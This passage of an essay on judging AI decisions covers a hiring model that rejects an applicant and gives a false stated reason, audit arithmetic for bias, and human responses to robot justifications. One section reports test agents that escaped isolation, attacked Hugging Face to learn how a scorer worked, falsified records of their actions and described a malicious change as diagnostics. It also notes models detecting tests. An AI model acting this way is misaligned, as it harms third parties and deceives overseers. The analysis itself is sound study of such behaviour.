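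It is unclear how much a system has to adapt before it counts as acting for reasons. Watkins (2025), in *Reasons for Non-Agents*, argues that there are reasons for a smoke detector to sound when there is smoke, even though it isn't an agent. If so, a device can reliably do what there is reason for it to do without acting for a reason. Stout can reply that the detector doesn't adapt enough, because it would go on sounding even if the noise sent people towards the fire. A language model adapts far more than that, though less reliably than we would like. Philosophers also disagree about whether animals act for reasons. Niederl, in *Why did the chicken really cross the road?*, cites Davidson, Alvarez and John Hyman as denying that they do, and Hanjo Glock as suggesting that they can.

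On an externalist view, the manager's way of justifying decisions counted the applicant's race against her. But the model's response to her name may not involve any way of justifying decisions, even a bad one. *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI* (2026) argues that some of a language model's behaviour is better explained in non-rational terms, and recommends learning from social scientists, who have long had to decide whether to call strange behaviour in another culture irrational. If names have the same effect whatever the job requires, that effect seems a good candidate for a non-rational explanation. In that case, the applicant's race was an operative factor in the decision, but we can leave open whether it was the system's reason.

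### What is there to judge?

We can judge much about the rejection without deciding whether the model has reasons. The table applies five questions to the original case, in which the applicant meets every requirement and the model writes "not enough experience". The developer is the company that trained the model, and the deployer is the firm that uses it to hire.

| What we judge | What we ask | In the applicant's case |
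|---|---|---|
| The deed | What happened to her, and was it justified? | She met every requirement and lost an interview |
| The operative factor | What would have changed the decision? | A white-sounding name |
| The explanation | Is it true, and does it report what mattered? | No, and more experience wouldn't have helped her |
| The disposition | What does the system do with similar files? | Nobody knows until someone tests many of them |
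| The choices of developer and deployer | What did they know, and what could they have checked? | It depends on their tests and warnings |

The firm wronged her by using the model to choose whom to interview, because the model in effect applies a rule that counts her race against her. This holds even if discrimination requires someone to treat race as a reason and the model has no reasons. Suppose a firm gave a clerk a points table that took marks off Black applicants, and the clerk added up the marks without knowing what each column stood for. The clerk wouldn't be treating race as a reason, but the firm would still be wronging the applicants. The firm in our case may not have known what rule it was using. It owes her the interview even so, but its blame depends on whether it took reasonable care, as the manager's did when he was unaware of his bias.

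Calling the model's explanation a lie would imply that the model believed something else. But the firm adopts the explanation as its own when it sends it to her in a letter. If the firm does not know whether experience affected the decision, it is at fault for telling her that experience did, even if nobody there meant to deceive her. It could honestly write that a model rejected her and that the firm has not established why. If the model rejects another applicant because he lacks a licence the law requires, but gives the reason as "poor formatting", the firm should correct the explanation and keep the decision.

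The model's disposition matters more than one manager's would. A biased manager can deny the applicant only one job, but if many firms use the same model, she may face the same bias wherever she applies. The model's disposition is also easier to study, because the firm can run the model on thousands of files, whereas a manager would get tired or suspicious of the questions. However, some models seem to detect when they are being tested.

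Keshet concludes that responsibility stays with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use these systems. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, argues that an AI system can itself be accountable if it has strong enough commitments to the relevant norms. He thinks we can test for such commitments by checking whether the system can adjust itself appropriately to keep pursuing a goal while making the best use of its resources.

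Even if our model passed that test, the firm would still have to answer for using it, just as it does for the managers it appoints. How we divide the blame between developer and firm depends on what each knew. A developer that found the effect of names and kept quiet deserves most of the blame. But if the developer warned its customers and the firm failed to test its own files, the firm deserves more.

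### From a pattern to one rejection

When an audit finds a bias, its figures can limit how likely it is that the bias changed a particular decision. In an invented example, an auditor randomly picks 100 of 200 files and gives them a trait, such as a name common among Black Americans. The system rejects 62 of the files with the trait and 38 of those without it. The trait clearly affects the system's decisions, but how likely is it that the system would have accepted a given one of the 62 files without the trait?

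The system might reject a file whether or not it has the trait, accept it either way, reject it only with the trait, or reject it only without the trait. The two rejection rates limit how many files can be in each group. Because the auditor assigned the trait at random, we can treat both sets of 100 files as having the same mix of these groups. Files that the system would reject either way therefore contribute equally to the 62 rejections with the trait and the 38 without it, so there can be at most 38 of them in each set. The system therefore rejected at least 62 − 38 = 24 files only because they had the trait.

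The probability that the trait made the difference for the file we picked is therefore at least 24/62, or about 39 per cent. The table shows the two extremes for every 100 files.

| What the system would do | If the trait never helps | If the trait always matters |
|---|---|---|
| Reject with or without the trait | 38 | 0 |
| Reject only with the trait | 24 | 62 |
| Reject only without the trait | 0 | 38 |
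| Accept with or without the trait | 38 | 0 |

Both columns produce exactly the results the auditor saw. In the second, the trait made the difference to all 62 rejected files, so the true probability could be anywhere from 39 to 100 per cent. If we had independent grounds to think the trait never helps anyone, the probability would be exactly 24/62.

The calculation treats 62 and 38 per cent as the system's true rates, ignoring sampling error. It also assumes that each file would get one definite result with the trait and one without it, and that the decision on one file doesn't affect the decision on another. That second assumption would be false if the firm had a fixed number of interviews to give. Finally, the calculation assumes that we know nothing about the file except that it has the trait and the system rejected it.

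A court couldn't tell from the pattern alone whether the trait more likely than not made the difference to this file, because 39 per cent is the lowest the probability could be, not an estimate of it. But the firm can't argue that the trait may have made no difference to anyone, since it made a difference to at least 24 of the 62. If the firm can't tell which ones, it should reconsider all 62.

With a language model, the firm can usually tell whether the trait made the difference by running the same model on the file with and without it. It could hardly do this with the manager, who would remember the file. If the model's answers vary from run to run, the firm can run each version many times. Suppose the model rejects the file in 90 of 100 runs with the trait and in 30 of 100 without it. At most 30 of the 90 rejections would have happened without the trait, so the trait made the difference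 in at least 60.

Rerunning the decision with the trait changed requires the firm to have kept the version of the model that made it, along with the model's instructions and settings. An unchanged result doesn't rule out the trait's influence, since the trait and something else may each have been enough for a rejection.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, told each agent to break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. Its developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be broken into that way. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

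Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI examining what had happened. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents' main goal seemed to be learning how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than stealing answers.

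The agents could already produce the data they needed as proof. They didn't just submit it because they took the scorer to be checking *how* they had obtained it. In fact OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have passed without attacking anyone. Like the referee who blows his whistle after 85 minutes, they acted on a false assumption. (METR writes freely of what the agents believed and wanted. We can read this as a description of what guided their behaviour, whatever we decide about their minds.)

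METR's finding about motive doesn't change how the attack should be judged. A student who breaks into an examiner's office to read the marking scheme and one who breaks in to copy the answers have both broken in to cheat. Hugging Face had not agreed to let the agents in for either purpose. Many of the agents acknowledged in their chains of thought that the attack was outside their task. One continued anyway, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it."

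The agents' disposition does have to be judged differently. If they had only wanted answers, OpenAI could have dealt with much of the problem by keeping answers out of their reach. But agents that try to learn how to fool a scorer threaten any test that uses one, even if there are no answers to steal. METR found that some agents had also learned to falsify parts of the record of their own actions, and had done so in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though all the cases it found were small trials. In the cases METR saw, the agents reasoned about falsifying these records to deceive the scorer, not people. That is somewhat reassuring about their aims, but people also rely on those records.

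The motive also affects what OpenAI should fix. The agents had a use for information about scoring because they faced tasks that nobody could complete honestly and thought the scorer was strict. Removing those tasks would take away much of that incentive, but guarding the answers more closely would not.

Other criticisms of OpenAI would apply even if the agents had been trying to get the answers. It had turned off one model's cybersecurity filters for the test. It also knew that agents had been misusing one of its internal systems, because they had caused an outage there on 4 July. OpenAI paused some of its tests, reinstalled the system, and let the experiments restart on 7 July.

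At least one agent gave a false reason when it submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and described the change as temporary diagnostics. That description would be just as misleading whichever motive METR had found.

METR's evidence about motive is weaker than its evidence that the attack happened. METR had an AI model read the transcripts of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label each agent's apparent reason or reasons.

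| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords and keys | 66 |
| Exploring in case something turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Getting a target reset | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

Since 97 and 89 add up to 186, at least 86 of the 100 agents had both of the first two labels. The claim that the agents weren't mainly after answers therefore depends on deciding which motive was stronger in agents that usually had both. The model classified the main motive as understanding the scorer for about 60 of them and as finding solutions or records for about 30. METR says it was often unclear which of these two motives an agent had. An agent might want records of other attempts because they contained solutions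 or because they showed how the scorer worked.

METR didn't have time to check these labels in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that assigned them, was also one of the two models that took part in the attack, and METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. For example, its description of the malicious code change didn't make clear that the change was malicious. The 100 agents weren't a random sample of the 700, because they all joined in the same hour, when the attack was already under way. JAN183411, which became one of the main coordinators, wrote that it might find earlier agents' logs "for exact task", which sounds closer to looking for answers.

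The labels also depend on chains of thought, which can leave out what moved a model. But the agents' behaviour supports METR's conclusion. Before the attack, they had spent most of their messages on ways to fool the scorer, and many were already confident that their own task had no proper solution to steal. Another coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test's targets. It seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection, as we would expect if that hope had moved it. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of time.

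This is reasonable evidence about the agents as a group, but it doesn't establish the main motive of any particular agent. A better test would be to repeat the exercise in a sealed environment, tell some of the agents that the scorer ignores how they obtain their proof, and see whether they are less likely to attack than the others. METR couldn't run experiments on the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after the attack.

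### How people respond to a machine's justification

*The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments in which a total of 3,596 participants judged robots that had to break one norm to follow another. Explanations gave the reason the robot had acted, while justifications also included the norms and values the action upheld. Justifications reduced disapproval and restored trust more than explanations alone did, even among people who thought the robot had made the wrong choice. The researchers conclude that people can blame a robot for a particular action and still think it generally competent to make decisions.

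These participants seem to have judged the action separately from the robot's disposition, which is sensible. But a justification is good evidence about a robot's disposition only if the values it cites guided the robot. Suppose a care robot withholds a patient's records from his daughter and says it was protecting his privacy. If privacy played no part in the decision, the justification gives us no reason to expect the robot to protect his privacy next time.

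*Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019) reports a smaller experiment comparing three ways for a robot to explain itself. In one dialogue, a person asks the robot why it didn't leave a shop while holding everything, which rules it would have broken by doing so, and why that would have been worse. The reported statistics imply 89 participants. They found the researchers' own kind of explanation easier to understand than the other two. The type of explanation accounted for about 25 per cent of the variation in their ratings (F(2, 86) = 14.26, p < .001).

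A much clearer explanation evidently need not make people trust the robot much more. Participants rated how far they trusted it "to obey norms in a principled way". The type of explanation accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in these ratings, but the difference between the researchers' version and one of the alternatives fell just short of statistical significance (p = .060).

Justifications don't always reassure people. In *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch studied offers that seem too generous, such as a cookie that comes with two dollars. Without a good explanation, people imagine hidden risks or bad intentions, called "phantom costs". In earlier studies, a robot justified the offer by saying it had eaten cookies with friends. Lebrun and colleagues thought this implausible for a robot, and found that plausible explanations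 made people less suspicious. Checking for plausibility protects people from absurd reasons, but not from false reasons that sound plausible, such as "not enough experience".

People may also hold robots to a different standard from humans. Earlier American studies found that people blame a robot more than a person for refusing to sacrifice one life to save several. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz ran two experiments comparing judgments in the United States and Japan, and found similar patterns of blame.

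The words used to describe a robot's actions can also affect how people judge it. In *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots*, participants first read stories that described the robot's actions in mental terms, and they held it more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones. When the researchers removed the mental terms and clarified the question about responsibility, participants gave the robot more praise for good consequences and rated those actions as more intentional. Because the researchers changed both the description and the question, we can't attribute the whole difference to the mental terms. Still, a news report that a model "wanted" to reject someone may influence how readers assign blame before they know how it reached its decision.

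A firm could use studies like these to find out which explanations rejected applicants will accept. They would probably accept "You have less than the three years' experience this job requires", since it is clear and plausible and appeals to a rule. They could accept it just as readily if the model had actually rejected them because of their names.
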